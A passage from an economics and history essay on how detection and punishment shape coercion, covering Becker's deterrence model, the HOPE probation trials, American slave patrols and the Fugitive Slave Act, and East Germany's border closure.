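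These results only partly apply to people who cannot quit. Coerced workers would probably also avoid acts they expect a device to reveal, but an employer who holds them by force has less reason to share the gains. A matatu owner who demanded longer hours without lowering the target would risk losing her driver, whose next best option was worth about $7 a day. If the driver could not leave, the owner could demand the longer hours and keep the target unchanged. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer gains more from each unit of force when he can observe effort, so better measurement may lead him to use more force.

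The drivers' approval of the tracker is even less likely to carry over to forced labor. They valued the owner's trust partly because it made their jobs more pleasant and secure, while a forced laborer may not want to keep the job. Matatu owners could use the location data to see when a driver had taken a bumpy shortcut, but an employer who held workers by force could also use it to detect an escape and direct guards to the worker.

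## Certain or severe punishment when detection is cheap

By the deterrence condition, deterring an act worth 10 to a person takes a punishment worse than a loss of 200 if the chance of detection is 0.05, but only one worse than a loss of 12.5 if the chance is 0.8. Which combination is cheaper depends on how much it costs to catch people and to punish them.

### Why rare, harsh penalties can be cheapest

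Becker worked out which combination a government should choose to minimize the total loss to society. If people commit O offenses, the loss is

D(O) + C(p, O) + s·p·f·O.

D is the harm from offenses minus what offenders gain from them, and C is spending on police and courts. The last term is society's loss from punishment, and s is that loss per unit of f. For a fine, s is about zero because someone else receives the money. For torture, s is close to one. For prison, it is above one because prison harms the prisoner and also requires staff.

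Suppose the government halves p, the chance of catching an offender, and doubles f, the punishment. If offenders care only about the average punishment, they commit as many offenses as before. The total cost of punishment also stays the same, but the government spends less on catching people. It can repeat this and save money each time, so the cheapest policy is to catch hardly anyone and punish those few very severely.

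For example, suppose 20 people in 1,000 break a rule whatever the threat. If the probability of punishment (p) is 0.05 and the punishment (f) is 200, the government punishes one of them, who loses 200. If p is 0.8 and f is 12.5, it punishes sixteen, who also lose 200 in total, but it has to find sixteen times as many offenders. Becker thinks the money saved by finding fewer people may explain why England and similar countries punished so severely in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when they caught few offenders.

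Harsh punishment has drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. Becker notes, crediting Domar, that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is extreme. When an employer punishes by force, a worker who loses 200 may be unable to work.

Cheaper detection weakens the case for harsh penalties. In Becker's model, better police technology has an uncertain effect on the optimal probability of conviction but always lowers the optimal severity of punishment. He suggests that this is why punishments became milder as policing improved. If catching offenders cost nothing, the government could catch all of them and fine each one for the harm done. Some people would still offend because their gain exceeded the fine, and Becker's government would allow this because it counts their gain as a benefit. A coercer has no reason to count a worker's gain from disobeying, so he would set the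 penalty just above it.

Certainty and severity of punishment are substitutes for deterring a given act, but both often increase when the act matters more. In 1960, American courts convicted someone for about 58 percent of known murders and 13 percent of known burglaries. Murderers in state prisons served about ten years before their first release, and burglars served about two. A ruler who badly wants to stop something may therefore both watch closely and punish harshly.

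### Why certainty may deter more than severity

Judges have long believed that the chance of punishment matters more than its size. In Becker's model this can be true only if offenders like taking risks, but there are simpler explanations.

Impatience is one reason a long but unlikely prison sentence can deter less than a short, likely one. To someone who discounts the future by 20 percent a year, ten years in prison is only about five times as bad as one year. A 5 percent chance of ten years therefore deters about half as much as a 50 percent chance of one year, although the expected sentence, p × f, is the same. A fine is also limited by what a person owns. If someone owns 100 and the chance of detection is 0.05, the expected fine is at most 5, so a fine alone can't deter a gain of 10.

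Harsh penalties for minor acts also remove the deterrent to worse acts. A kidnapper who already faces execution faces no further punishment for killing the victim. The same is true of a slave who kills a pursuer, if his owner would kill him just for running away. Economists call this the problem of marginal deterrence, and the modern work on it starts with Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970.

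In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin adds that people who are arrested can lose their job and their family's respect, whatever sentence follows. This explanation may not apply to forced labor, because other workers are unlikely to think less of someone the overseer has caught.

Other quirks of judgment favor severity. *The Optimal Deterrence of Crime* (2019), a paper on drunk driving, points out that people tend to overweight small probabilities. If they treat a 5 percent chance of punishment as 10 percent, a rare penalty deters twice as much as p × f implies.

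Nagin's review of the evidence supports the view that certain punishment deters more than severe punishment. Severity did have an effect in California, where a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. People with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than similar people who had been tried for a second serious offense but convicted of a lesser one. But young people in Florida did not offend noticeably less once they turned 18 and faced harsher penalties in adult court, and longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Roodman's review of incarceration research for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy likewise found little deterrence from harsher sentences in most of the better studies.

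Changes in policing have had clearer effects. When German soldiers arrested the Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which visible police do less to deter, rose less. In Washington, terrorism alerts increased the police presence around the National Mall by roughly half, and crime fell. In a randomized experiment, doubling patrols at the places with the most crime reduced calls about crime by 6 to 13 percent.

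Nagin attributes deterrence to the certainty of apprehension. Almost none of the evidence for this concerns what happens after an arrest, so it does not show that mandatory prison terms work. Some unpleasant consequence is still necessary, but it can be small. In one experiment, the imminent threat of a short jail stay got people to pay overdue court fines.

In *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks*, a reply to a related article by Nagin and two colleagues, Kleck (2016) objects that this research assumes people know roughly how likely punishment is. He cites a survey of residents of large urban counties as evidence that people's beliefs about this risk have almost no connection with the actual risk. If so, a city may solve more crimes without deterring more people. The objection applies less to visible patrols, because a thief who sees an officer doesn't need to know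 the arrest rate. It also applies less to prisons and workplaces, where people can learn the odds by watching what happens to others.

Tyler (2025) ranks the certainty of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity. *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) criticizes studying them one at a time, because every punishment has some degree of all three. A longer sentence may do little to deter offenders unless they expect to be caught.

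### Trials of swift and certain punishment

The best-known test involved people on probation, whom a court lets live outside prison on conditions such as staying off drugs. In Hawaii's HOPE program, a judge warned probationers that every violation would bring an immediate but brief penalty, usually a stay in jail. Frequent drug tests made violations hard to hide. The 685 people who had spent at least three months in the program went from failing 49.3 percent of their drug tests to failing 6.5 percent, according to the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs. Those figures have no comparison group, and they omit people who left early.

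Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman then ran a randomized trial. Their report, *Managing Drug Involved Probationers With Swift and Certain Sanctions*, found that HOPE probationers spent about as many days in jail for violations as ordinary probationers, but in shorter, more frequent stays. The HOPE probationers spent a third as many days in prison for new convictions or revoked probation.

The federal government paid for a larger trial in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews trials of social programs, compares the two trials.

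| | Hawaii | Four other states |
|---|---|---|
| Probationers in the trial | 503 | 1,504 |
| Follow-up | 12 months | 21 months |
| Rearrested: HOPE | 21% | 40% |
| Rearrested: ordinary probation | 47% | 44% |
| Probation revoked: HOPE | 7% | 26% |
| Probation revoked: ordinary probation | 15% | 22% |

The second trial found no statistically significant difference in rearrests and only a marginally significant difference in revocations. *Outcome findings from the HOPE demonstration field experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016) reports that the four sites ran the program well, so poor execution is unlikely to explain these results. A separate trial in Delaware found no benefit either (*Project HOPE*, 2016). *Benefits and Costs of “Swift, Certain, and Fair” Supervision* reports that HOPE saved no money at three of the four sites and raised costs at the fourth.

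The Hawaii result may have been a fluke, or something about Hawaii's courts or probationers may have made the program work there. A 76-month follow-up in Hawaii found much smaller effects, but by then about 35 percent of the comparison group had moved into HOPE, which would hide some of the benefit.

In *Still HOPEful*, Humphreys and Kilmer (2020) defend the program by pointing out that drug use fell significantly in the four-state trial. The trial's researchers had said in advance that they would measure drug use, but their main article left this result out. If Humphreys and Kilmer are right, frequent testing reduced drug use, which it could detect, but did little to reduce other crimes. The trackers in Nairobi's minibuses had a similarly narrow effect. Frequent testing also uncovers more violations, which may be why two of the four sites revoked probation sooner under HOPE.

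### Why punishments can disappear as control tightens

Better detection catches a larger share of offenders but also deters some people from offending, so the number of punishments can rise or fall. Suppose 1,000 people could each gain from breaking a rule, with their gains spread evenly between 0 and 20, and the punishment is a loss of 20.

| Chance of detection | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
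| People who break the rule | 900 | 700 | 500 | 300 | 100 |
| Punishments | 90 | 210 | 250 | 210 | 90 |

A historian who finds 90 punishments in the records cannot tell whether nearly everyone ignored the rule or obeyed it. If the number fell from 250 to 90, control may have collapsed or become much tighter.

Better detection reduces the number of punishments when a 1 percent increase in the probability of detection, p, lowers offenses by more than 1 percent. Becker cites estimates for major American felonies that mostly fall below this threshold, which would mean that catching a larger share of those offenders increased the number of convictions.

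The number of punishments also depends on whether the penalty changes. In the example, a ruler who wants 900 of the 1,000 people to obey needs p × f to equal 18. He can impose a loss of 180 on 10 people a year or a loss of 20 on 90. If cheaper detection leads him to switch to the milder penalty, punishments become nine times as common, even though the same number of people obey.

Arrests per crime are no better as a measure. Nagin points out that police prevent most crime by being present, and a prevented crime adds nothing to either count, so the ratio omits the opportunities people passed up because the risk was too high. Similarly, Hawken and Kleiman found that new HOPE probationers were more likely than others to face a hearing and jail, but took less effort to supervise after a month or two. Someone who counted hearings in the third month could conclude that HOPE was the more lenient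 program.

The same problem affects counts of beatings on an estate or prisoners in a country. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer who can see and dictate his workers' effort never punishes them, yet they are worse off than when he has to punish them for failing.

To judge how tightly someone controls people, a researcher needs to know what would happen to a person who disobeyed. Researchers can compare recorded violations with an independent count, such as anonymous drug tests or unannounced measurements of traffic speed. They can also ask people what they think would happen to them if they disobeyed, since these beliefs deter them.

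A researcher also needs to know what workers give up by obeying. If escape attempts fall while pay rises, workers may just have less reason to leave, but tighter control is the likelier explanation if rations shrink and hours lengthen. The researcher needs the list of forbidden acts too, because a rule that everyone obeys may not appear in the punishment records.

### The argument over perfect enforcement

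Making detection as certain as possible may allow mild penalties to replace harsh ones, but one objection is that as offending falls, a larger share of the people punished may be innocent. Suppose a camera system checks a million drivers a day, catches 90 percent of offenders and wrongly accuses one innocent driver in 1,000. If 5,000 drivers offend, it issues 4,500 correct fines and about 1,000 mistaken ones. If the fines reduce the number of offenders to 500, it issues 450 correct fines and still about 1,000 mistaken ones, so more than two thirds of the people fined are innocent.

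Human reviewers could catch many of these mistakes, at the price of some of the labor that the cameras saved. Mistakes also weaken deterrence. If q is the chance that an innocent person gets punished, obeying the rule reduces the risk only from p to q, and the condition becomes

(p − q) × f > b.

A second objection is that loose enforcement has let people discover that some laws are bad. In a 2013 essay, *We Should All Have Something to Hide*, the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike asked how voters could have decided to legalize marijuana if nobody had ever been able to use it, or to allow same-sex marriage if nobody had ever seen a same-sex relationship. The argument is strongest where people need experience of an act to judge it, and weaker for acts such as robbery, whose harm is obvious to the victims. Strict enforcement might also turn voters against a bad law sooner, if the law burdens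 enough of them and they are free to vote against it.

Cheap detection also makes more acts worth forbidding. If a rule is worth 2 a day to an employer and checking compliance costs 5, he will leave it unenforced or never make it. Once a device can check for 1, he gains by enforcing it. Nairobi's minibus owners gained little from forbidding bumpy shortcuts until they could see which route a driver took. Each rule may carry only a mild penalty, but together the rules can leave a person with few decisions of their own.

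Defenders of certainty reply that the alternative is arbitrary. When the police catch 5 percent of offenders, one person pays heavily for what nineteen others did freely. Becker measures this inequality by the ratio of the standard deviation of punishment to its average, which is

√((1 − p)/p).

The ratio falls from 4.4 when p is 0.05 to 0.5 when p is 0.8. Certain punishment can also leave the police less room to choose whom to pursue. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that funds criminal justice research, suggests that predictable consequences make people trust and cooperate with the system more.

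The Niskanen Center's *Certainty as a Foundation for Justice* argues that if the likelihood of being caught deters most people, courts and prisons handle fewer people and can concentrate on the most persistent offenders. Durlauf and Nagin tentatively suggest that the United States could reduce crime without spending more by shortening sentences and putting the savings into policing.

This reply depends on governments making penalties milder as detection improves, which they may not do. A $200 fine costs offenders an average of $10 per offense if the police catch one offense in twenty. If cameras catch four in five, the average rises to $160, and the government would have to cut the fine to $12.50 to bring it back to $10. A government that keeps the revenue from fines has little reason to make that cut.

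Even when workers are punished, milder penalties reduce only the pain of punishment. A worker whom guards always catch and return to the estate without whipping is as unable to leave as one who stays for fear of a rare but terrible punishment. In either case the employer can offer less, because the worker has lost the chance of something better.

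## Overseers, patrols and the recapture of fugitives in American slavery

In the American South, slaveholders paid for most of the supervision in their own fields, but other people did much of the work of stopping escapes. According to the economic historian Bourne, fewer than a quarter of white Southerners held slaves, half of those held fewer than five, and slaves lived in groups of about ten on average in 1860. An owner of ten slaves could supervise their work himself, but he could not also guard the roads at night without help.

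### Overseers and drivers

Owners of large plantations often hired a white overseer. Francis Fredric, whose 1863 memoir described fifty years in slavery, wrote that estates with hundreds of slaves paid their overseers $1,200 to $1,400 a year (reprinted in Spartacus Educational's *Slave Overseers*). These overseers ran the whole property, so smaller plantations presumably paid less.

On a plantation with 200 slaves, an overseer's salary of $1,300 comes to $6.50 per slave. That is less than half the $15 a year for which a Virginia slaveholder named Charles Suttle hired out a seven-year-old boy, Anthony Burns, according to an 1856 history republished by Documenting the American South. Spread over ten slaves, the same salary would come to $130 each, more than twice the $50 a year that Suttle got for Burns a few years later.

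Some owners put a slave in charge instead of hiring an overseer. Fredric thought they did this partly to save the salary but mainly to get more work done, because they could threaten to flog an enslaved overseer if he did not drive the others hard. The owner still lost whatever that man would have produced in the field, but the overseer's teaching might make up for some of the loss. *Known To Be Equal to the Management* describes enslaved overseers of the colonial period who taught skilled workers as well as supervising them.

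Bookkeeping also made supervision cheaper. Thomas Affleck, a former bank bookkeeper who had moved from Scotland to Mississippi, thought his fellow cotton planters kept poor records, so he designed a standard account book for overseers to fill in. It appeared every year from 1848 to 1860, and overseers used it to record slaves' productivity, among other things, according to a Harvard Magazine article on the historian Caitlin Rosenthal's *Accounting for Slavery*. Rosenthal told Suciu (2019) that she was surprised by how complex plantation accounts were and how diligently overseers tracked output. An owner who lived elsewhere could use the book to compare work from month to month and to check on both the overseer and the slaves. But the overseer wrote the entries himself, so the owner still had to trust him or visit the plantation.

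### Patrols and who served in them

During the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, the colonies of Virginia and the Carolinas replaced private efforts to control slaves with public patrols, partly out of fear of revolt. By the end of the Revolutionary era, patrols outside the towns were separate from the militia, constables and sheriffs, according to *Investigating Patrollers*, a review in Commonplace of Hadden's *Slave Patrols*, the standard history. Hadden finds both "respectable" men and poor whites among the patrollers.

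A North Carolina statute, quoted in Teaching Tolerance's *Laws of North Carolina*, shows how a state could raise patrols without hiring anyone. A captain had to appoint patrollers or pay a $10 fine. Any three patrollers could give up to fifteen lashes to a slave they found away from the owner's land without a written permit, unless they had reason to think the slave was going to or from preaching. Nobody had to serve more than six months in two years. In return, patrollers were excused from road work, jury service and most militia duty. The exemption from road work shifted part of the burden of patrolling to other people, who had to mend the roads in their place.

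Compulsory patrol service made holding slaves cheaper for their owners. Suppose that patrolling a district takes $200 worth of men's time a year, and that 25 of its 100 white households own slaves. If every household serves equally, the slaveholders contribute $50 worth of time and their neighbors contribute $150. An owner who buys ten more slaves doesn't have to serve any longer, so the patrol adds nothing to his cost of holding them by force. If he had to hire guards instead, each purchase would raise his costs.

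A patrol that whipped people for visiting a neighboring farm mainly protected the owners' property, although households without slaves may have wanted some of this protection too, since a revolt would also have endangered them. *A New Perspective on Antebellum Slavery* (2001) finds that slave prices were associated with patrol statutes and with laws on freeing slaves, and concludes that public policy contributed to slavery's profitability. The association fits the argument about cost, but states where slaves were more valuable may also have had more reason to pass such laws.

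### Running away

The historians John Hope Franklin and Loren Schweninger estimated that at least 50,000 slaves ran away each year, most of them briefly and within the South. According to Wingert's *Fugitive Slave Renditions and the Proslavery Crisis of Confidence in Federalism, 1850–1860* (2023), only about 1,000 to 3,000 people a year reached the free states, out of an enslaved population approaching 4 million.

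An owner could advertise a runaway in the newspapers and offer a reward. This was a cheap way to employ enforcers, because he paid only if someone succeeded, and strangers did the searching at their own risk. The method worked only if they recognized the runaway. Burns, who planned from boyhood to escape, resolved never to stay long with one employer, so that fewer people could identify him.

An owner's risk of permanently losing a slave to escape varied greatly by place. Delaware, Maryland and Missouri had less than 6 percent of the slaves in 1850 but 36 percent of the runaways, according to Time. A slave there was almost nine times as likely to escape as one elsewhere. Weingast, in *The Fugitive Slave Act*, argues that even 1,000 runaways a year were a serious matter for owners in the border states. Many responded by selling young men, who were the most likely to run, to the Deep South,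 where prices were higher and free soil was far away.

### The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850

An owner whose slave reached a free state could seize the person himself or ask the authorities for help. In 1842 the Supreme Court ruled that the national government, not the states, was responsible for enforcing the law on fugitives. Several northern states then forbade their officials to assist slaveholders and closed their jails to them. Owners could no longer use local police and jails for free, and they asked the national government to provide replacements.

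In the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, Congress allowed federal commissioners, who were part-time court officers, to order a person's return after a short hearing at which the accused could not testify. Marshals who refused to carry out a warrant faced a $1,000 fine, and if a prisoner escaped, they owed the claimant the full value of the prisoner's labor. Marshals could call on bystanders, since the Act commanded "all good citizens" to help. Anyone who hid or rescued a fugitive risked six months in prison, a fine of up to $1,000 and a further $1,000 in damages to the owner.

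Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, the claimant paid the ordinary fees for recapturing a fugitive. A commissioner received $10 for sending someone back and $5 for releasing them, a difference that defenders of the law attributed to extra paperwork and critics called a bribe. Each person who made the arrest received $5. But if the claimant swore that he feared a rescue, the arresting officer had to take the fugitive back to the owner's state with as many guards as the officer thought necessary, and the United States Treasury paid for them. The owner therefore paid the smallest share of the total cost where resistance was strongest.

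The fees paid to commissioners under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 were too small to attract many enforcers. Commissioners had no salary and relied on law practices or political careers among neighbors who often hated the Act. In Detroit, a commissioner turned away a Tennessee slaveholder within weeks of the law's passage, saying that issuing a warrant would cost him money and damage his reputation. Another, in Columbus, Ohio, locked his office and fled town on horseback when two Kentuckians asked for help. James Mason, the senator who introduced the bill, had wanted one to three commissioners in every northern county, but only about forty handled fugitive cases that decade.

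Four commissioners accounted for half of all returns. One, Richard McAllister of Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, sent fifteen people into slavery by the end of 1852. His law practice failed, his church ostracized him, activists nearly burned down his house, and he resigned. The government relied on temporary deputies for arrests, and they took part in about three quarters of the 81 arrests up to the end of 1854, according to Dickinson College's *1850 Fugitive Slave Law*.

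### What it cost to bring someone back

Opponents of the Act made each return as expensive as they could. Black-led committees watched the federal offices and found lawyers for about two thirds of the accused. The lawyers asked for adjournments, and the claimants had to pay for lodging and guards in the meantime. At least eighteen claimants also faced charges such as kidnapping in state and local courts.

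Cost figures survive for several cases. Wingert reports what three owners spent. The other figures come from Pinsker (2018), in *After 1850*, The Huntington's *Extraordinary Expenses* (2021), and The Liberator's 1854 newspaper report, *Cost of Burns’ Rendition*.

| Case | Year | Reported cost | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, Harrisburg | 1850 | $1,450 | Owner |
| John Weston, Indianapolis | 1857 | $750 | Owner |
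| Moses Horner, Philadelphia | 1860 | over $1,100 | Owner |
| One journey, Harrisburg to Maryland | by 1853 | over $233 | Billed to the government |
| Shadrach Minkins (rescued) and Thomas Sims, Boston | 1851 | $7,187.55 | Treasury |
| Anthony Burns, Boston | 1854 | nearly $27,000 | Treasury |

The owner in the first case sold the two people for $1,500, so he made $50 from the pursuit. Mason himself complained in February 1851 that owners could recover their slaves only "at the full cost of the slave".

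Charles Devens, the Boston marshal who submitted the bill for Minkins and Sims, had tried to avoid enforcing the law. When a slaveholder offered him $200 to arrest a Virginia woman, Devens warned her and found her a lawyer. President Fillmore suspected that Devens had padded his expenses as a further act of resistance, but the Treasury paid them.

Burns had escaped from Virginia and was working in Boston when Suttle found him in May 1854. A crowd attacked the courthouse, trying to free him, and one of the marshal's guards died. Famous Trials' *Orders of President Franklin Pierce in the Anthony Burns Affair 1854* records that Pierce then telegraphed the government's attorney in Boston to "incur any expense deemed necessary". On June 2, at least 1,000 militiamen, 140 federal troops and 125 temporary deputies turned out with a cannon to move Burns a third of a mile to a ship.

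The Treasury paid about $14,000 for the militia. The figure of nearly $27,000 covers extra police and soldiers but not the regular officers' fees. Long Road to Justice's *Anthony Burns and the Fugitive Slave Act* gives a total of $40,000, without a breakdown. It also quotes a letter in which Burns, by then in chains in the South, told his friends that his owner would take $800 for him. The extra guards alone had cost more than thirty times that price, and Suttle would hardly have spent that much of his own money to recover Burns.

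Pierce wanted to prove that the fugitive slave law worked everywhere, and federal officials did return Burns from Boston. But Burns was the last person they returned from New England before the Civil War. A Massachusetts law of 1855 punished state officials and militiamen who helped recapture fugitives, and House Divided notes that no owner tried to recover anyone in Boston again.

Across the country, federal officials arrested 135 people under the Act between 1850 and 1860 and sent 107 of them back. An earlier historian, Stanley Campbell, found a similar rate of return among those arrested and concluded that commissioners had enforced the law faithfully. But 1,000 to 3,000 people escaped to the North each year, so officials sent back about one in a hundred, or fewer. Even counting people whom slave catchers seized without a hearing, Pinsker thinks that those who got across the border were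 at least ten times more likely to stay free than to be caught.

### Slave prices and the 1850 Act

If the Act made slaves easier to hold, buyers should have paid more for them, especially near the free states. Lennon (2016), in *Slave Escape, Prices, and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850*, estimates the law's effect by comparing how prices changed after 1850 in the northern slave states, where a runaway had a short journey, and in the southern ones, where the law could make little difference. Suppose the average price rose 50 percent in Maryland, from $600 to $900, and 25 percent in Mississippi, from $800 to $1,000. Maryland's price would have risen 20 percent relative to Mississippi's (1.50/1.25 = 1.20). The comparison removes anything that raised prices by the same percentage everywhere.

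Lennon finds that the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 raised slave prices in the northern slave states by up to 35 percent relative to the southern ones. He finds no such effect when he repeats the analysis as if the law had taken effect in other years. After the Act, newspaper advertisements for runaways also became less frequent and offered smaller rewards.

Two earlier drafts measure a different quantity, the share of the regional price gap that disappeared. Lennon (2014) estimates it at 25 to 33 percent, and Lennon (2015), using probate records, at 23 to 27 percent. He considers these minimum estimates of how much escape had depressed prices, because the Act reduced the risk without ending it. He also infers that the risk of escape could have moved slaves south even if they had been equally productive everywhere.

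The main difficulty is that the law returned so few people. Buyers may have expected it to work better than it did, and its reputation may have discouraged people from escaping. But slaveholders were already complaining about it in its first winter. The advertisements are also ambiguous, since an owner might stop advertising either because fewer slaves escaped or because he no longer thought pursuit was worth the money.

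The size of the effect is also hard to explain by escapes alone. Delaware, Maryland and Missouri had at most about 190,000 slaves in 1850. If they accounted for 36 percent of 1,000 to 3,000 escapes, they lost 360 to 1,080 people a year, or 0.2 to 0.6 percent. Let R be what a slave earns the owner in a year, r the yearly rate at which a buyer discounts the future, and h the yearly chance of escape. The slave is then worth about

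R/(r + h).

With r at 8 percent, removing the risk entirely would raise this value by only 2 to 7 percent. The increase would be larger for young men, who escaped more often. It would also be larger if owners could spend less on guarding people or make fewer concessions to keep them from leaving. The Act probably raised prices near the border, but the upper estimate of 35 percent seems too high unless these indirect savings were several times larger than the losses from escape.

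### Work that was easy to watch, and work that was not

Planters cut the cost of supervision by organizing work so that one person could see everyone. In a gang, people moved across a field together at a set pace, and a driver could tell at once who had fallen behind. Louisiana sugar planters went further and ran field and mill work by the clock. Cotton and sugar suited this kind of control because much of the work needed effort more than care. Fenoaltea expects pain to be most effective in this kind of work.

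Owners who could not watch people so closely had to bargain with them. Suttle hired Burns out to employers miles away and depended on his good conduct. When Burns, still a boy, refused to go back to a man who had treated him badly, Suttle gave in. Burns later turned down another employer who had already arranged to keep him. Brunk's *Turbulence* describes slaves and apprentices in Maryland, close to Pennsylvania, negotiating with the people who held them. Owners there often used term slavery, which promised freedom after a fixed number of years and so gave a slave a reason to wait rather than flee.

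Slaveholders away from the border also used rewards. Bruchko finds that cotton planters in South Carolina let slaves earn and own some property, under careful limits, as part of a strategy of control. People with something to lose cost less to hold, much like free workers who earn an employment rent.

### War and emancipation

The Civil War drew many of the enforcers into the army. In October 1862 the Confederacy exempted one white man from conscription on each plantation with twenty or more slaves, because owners feared that nobody would be left to control the slaves. Poorer soldiers resented the exemption, which once again made them carry more of the burden of protecting other men's slave property.

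In May 1861 the Union general Benjamin Butler refused to return three men who had escaped to his fort in Virginia, and in March 1862 Congress forbade army officers to send fugitives back. A slave near the army now had to travel a few miles to freedom instead of a few hundred. Roughly half a million people had reached Union lines by the end of the war. Owners had fewer men to stop fugitives just as the journey became shorter, so these escapes do not show which change mattered more.

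Emancipation offers a test of whether force had been getting work out of enslaved people. Bleakley (2025) reasons that if coercion made labor cheaper, landowners in slave states should have been willing to pay more for land, and land values should have dropped when slavery ended. Land values did drop, but the war had also wrecked much of the South.

Bleakley and Rhode (2022) compare counties on either side of the border between free and slave states before the Civil War. Land was worth less on the slave side, and free workers earned more there, which suggests that they disliked working in a slave society. Slavery therefore does not seem to have benefited landowners near the border. But slaves could escape most easily there, so coercion may have been more profitable in the Deep South.

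Hours of work are more direct evidence. The economic historians Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that the rural Black population of the cotton South worked 28 to 37 percent fewer hours per person after emancipation, as women and children left the fields and men worked shorter days. By these estimates, people had worked about 40 to 60 percent more hours under slavery than they did once they could refuse, though low wages after the war may explain part of the difference.

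## Walls, exit visas and bans on emigration

Slaveholders near free soil had to make concessions that owners in the Deep South could often avoid, because their slaves had somewhere to run. A government can remove that option for a whole population by closing the country's border. This is a form of exit control, meaning any measure that stops people from leaving an employer, estate or country, and it affects even workers whom nobody guards.

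Suppose a worker could earn 14 a day abroad but would give up 3 a day to avoid moving, so her employer has to pay her at least 11 to keep her. If the border closes and the best alternative job at home pays 7, he can cut her pay to 7 without spending anything on weapons or guards. Other employers of workers like her can do the same. If he already uses force, she loses even more, because in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model employers also use more coercion when workers' outside options are worse.

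Closing the border helps employers less when they compete with one another for scarce workers, because the best offer from another domestic employer limits how far each can cut pay.

The cost of guarding a border depends mainly on its length, and much less on how many people live behind it. Let F be the yearly cost of the border and v the yearly cost of guarding one worker. The border is cheaper if the number of workers is greater than

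F/v.

East Germany spent nearly 1 billion marks on its border troops in 1983. If it had instead hired one guard for every eleven workers, the ratio in the Soviet camps in 1953, and paid each guard 12,000 marks a year, guarding each worker would have cost about 1,090 marks. The border was therefore cheaper for any workforce above about 920,000. East Germany had more than 8 million workers, so the border troops cost roughly 120 marks per worker, about a tenth of a month's wages. The comparison favors the border somewhat, since camp guards also made prisoners work. No single employer would have paid for the border, because most of the benefit would have gone to others.

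### East Germany before and after the Wall

About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, and around half were under 25, according to the city of Berlin's *Construction of the Berlin Wall*. Many were well educated. Babel's *The Berlin Wall appeared 64 years ago* reports that the working-age share of the population fell from 70.5 percent before the Second World War to 61 percent in 1960. War deaths must explain part of the fall.

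The East German government had already fortified the border with West Germany in 1952. It cleared and plowed a strip of land, put up barbed wire and let only permit holders into a zone five kilometers deep. Emigration continued because East Germans could still walk or take a train into West Berlin. About 200,000 people moved to the West in 1960 alone. On August 13, 1961, the government closed this route by sealing off West Berlin.

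German History in Documents and Images' *Statistics on East German Resettlers, Refugees, and Escapees (1961–1990)* shows how people left afterward.

| | 1962 | 1965 | 1975 | 1985 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped through the border fortifications | 5,761 | 2,329 | 673 | 160 | 590 |
| Fled by other routes, such as third countries | 10,980 | 9,557 | 5,338 | 3,324 | 9,115 |
| Left with permission | 4,615 | 17,666 | 10,274 | 18,752 | 29,033 |
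| Political prisoners ransomed by West Germany | – | 1,555 | 1,158 | 2,669 | 1,048 |

Building the Wall was cheap compared with staffing the border. The German Way puts the cost of the 45,000 concrete slabs in the 1975 version at over 16 million marks, about what the border troops cost in a week. The border zone also took up more than 6 percent of the country's land, and people could do little or no productive work there.

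Most people who tried to escape East Germany never reached the border fence. An East German army study counted 4,956 people who tried to cross the inner German border between January 1974 and November 1979. Police caught about 80 percent of them in the outer border zone, and only 229 got across. Mines and automatic shrapnel devices stopped fewer than a hundred.

Someone caught at the border doesn't get the benefit of leaving, so the deterrence condition has to change. If B is the value of reaching the West, an attempt is worthwhile only if

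(1 − p) × B > p × f.

With about a 95% chance of being caught, trying to escape was worthwhile only if the benefit of reaching the West was more than twenty times the punishment. People caught escaping typically served one to two years in prison. Someone who expected 18 months would have had to value reaching the West more than avoiding about 31 years in prison, even ignoring the risk of death. Because few attempts succeeded, a fairly short sentence was enough to deter most people.

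In early 1989 East German economists calculated that each arrest at the border cost 2.1 million marks, three times what an average working person was worth to the state. That calculation leaves out the people the border deterred from trying to leave. If the border kept 100,000 people a year from leaving, the border troops cost about 10,000 marks for each of them.

### What the state did with people who could not leave

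Military service is the clearest case of coercion that closing the border made possible. According to the Library of Congress's *The Warsaw Pact and the National People's Army*, the East German government had relied on volunteers because it thought it could not enforce conscription while young men could leave. Five weeks after the border closed, NZPA-Reuter reported that parliament was about to consider compulsory service, and conscription began in 1962.

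The government also tried to get more work for the same pay. Kopstein's *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany* describes how hard this had been while the border was open. When managers introduced piece rates honestly in the late 1940s, wages fell and workers often left for other enterprises, and the most skilled could go to the West. Managers who feared losing workers therefore set output targets that were easy to beat, and at one chemical plant wages rose four times as fast as productivity in 1948.

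After August 13, 1961, workers at a Berlin carbon factory called for a national production drive, according to the 1963 congress record of the ruling party, the SED. The party's journal, Neuer Weg (1980), explains that productivity had to rise faster than wages. An employer would be expected to make this kind of demand once his workers had a worse outside option.

How much the government gained is less clear. Time reported that the Wall had kept technicians in the country and contributed substantially to a rise in production. Another Time article described passive resistance and more than 850,000 days lost to absenteeism in one quarter, only about a tenth of a day per worker. Neither article separates the effect of the Wall from changes in investment and planning.

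Workers also kept some bargaining power, because factories were still short of labor. At a spinning mill in Brandenburg in 1968, directors paid themselves bonuses of a month's salary or more, while production workers got about a third of a month's wage. After the workers protested, party officials made the directors repay the money and raised the workers' bonuses.

Reichel, in *Verhinderten Arbeiter die DDR-Wirtschaftsreform?*, uses this case to dispute Kopstein's claim that workers blocked the economic reforms of the 1960s. He takes the decline in labor disputes between 1963 and 1969 as evidence that workers did not reject reform. But disputes might also have declined because workers could no longer threaten to leave, and we can't tell from the number of disputes which explanation is right.

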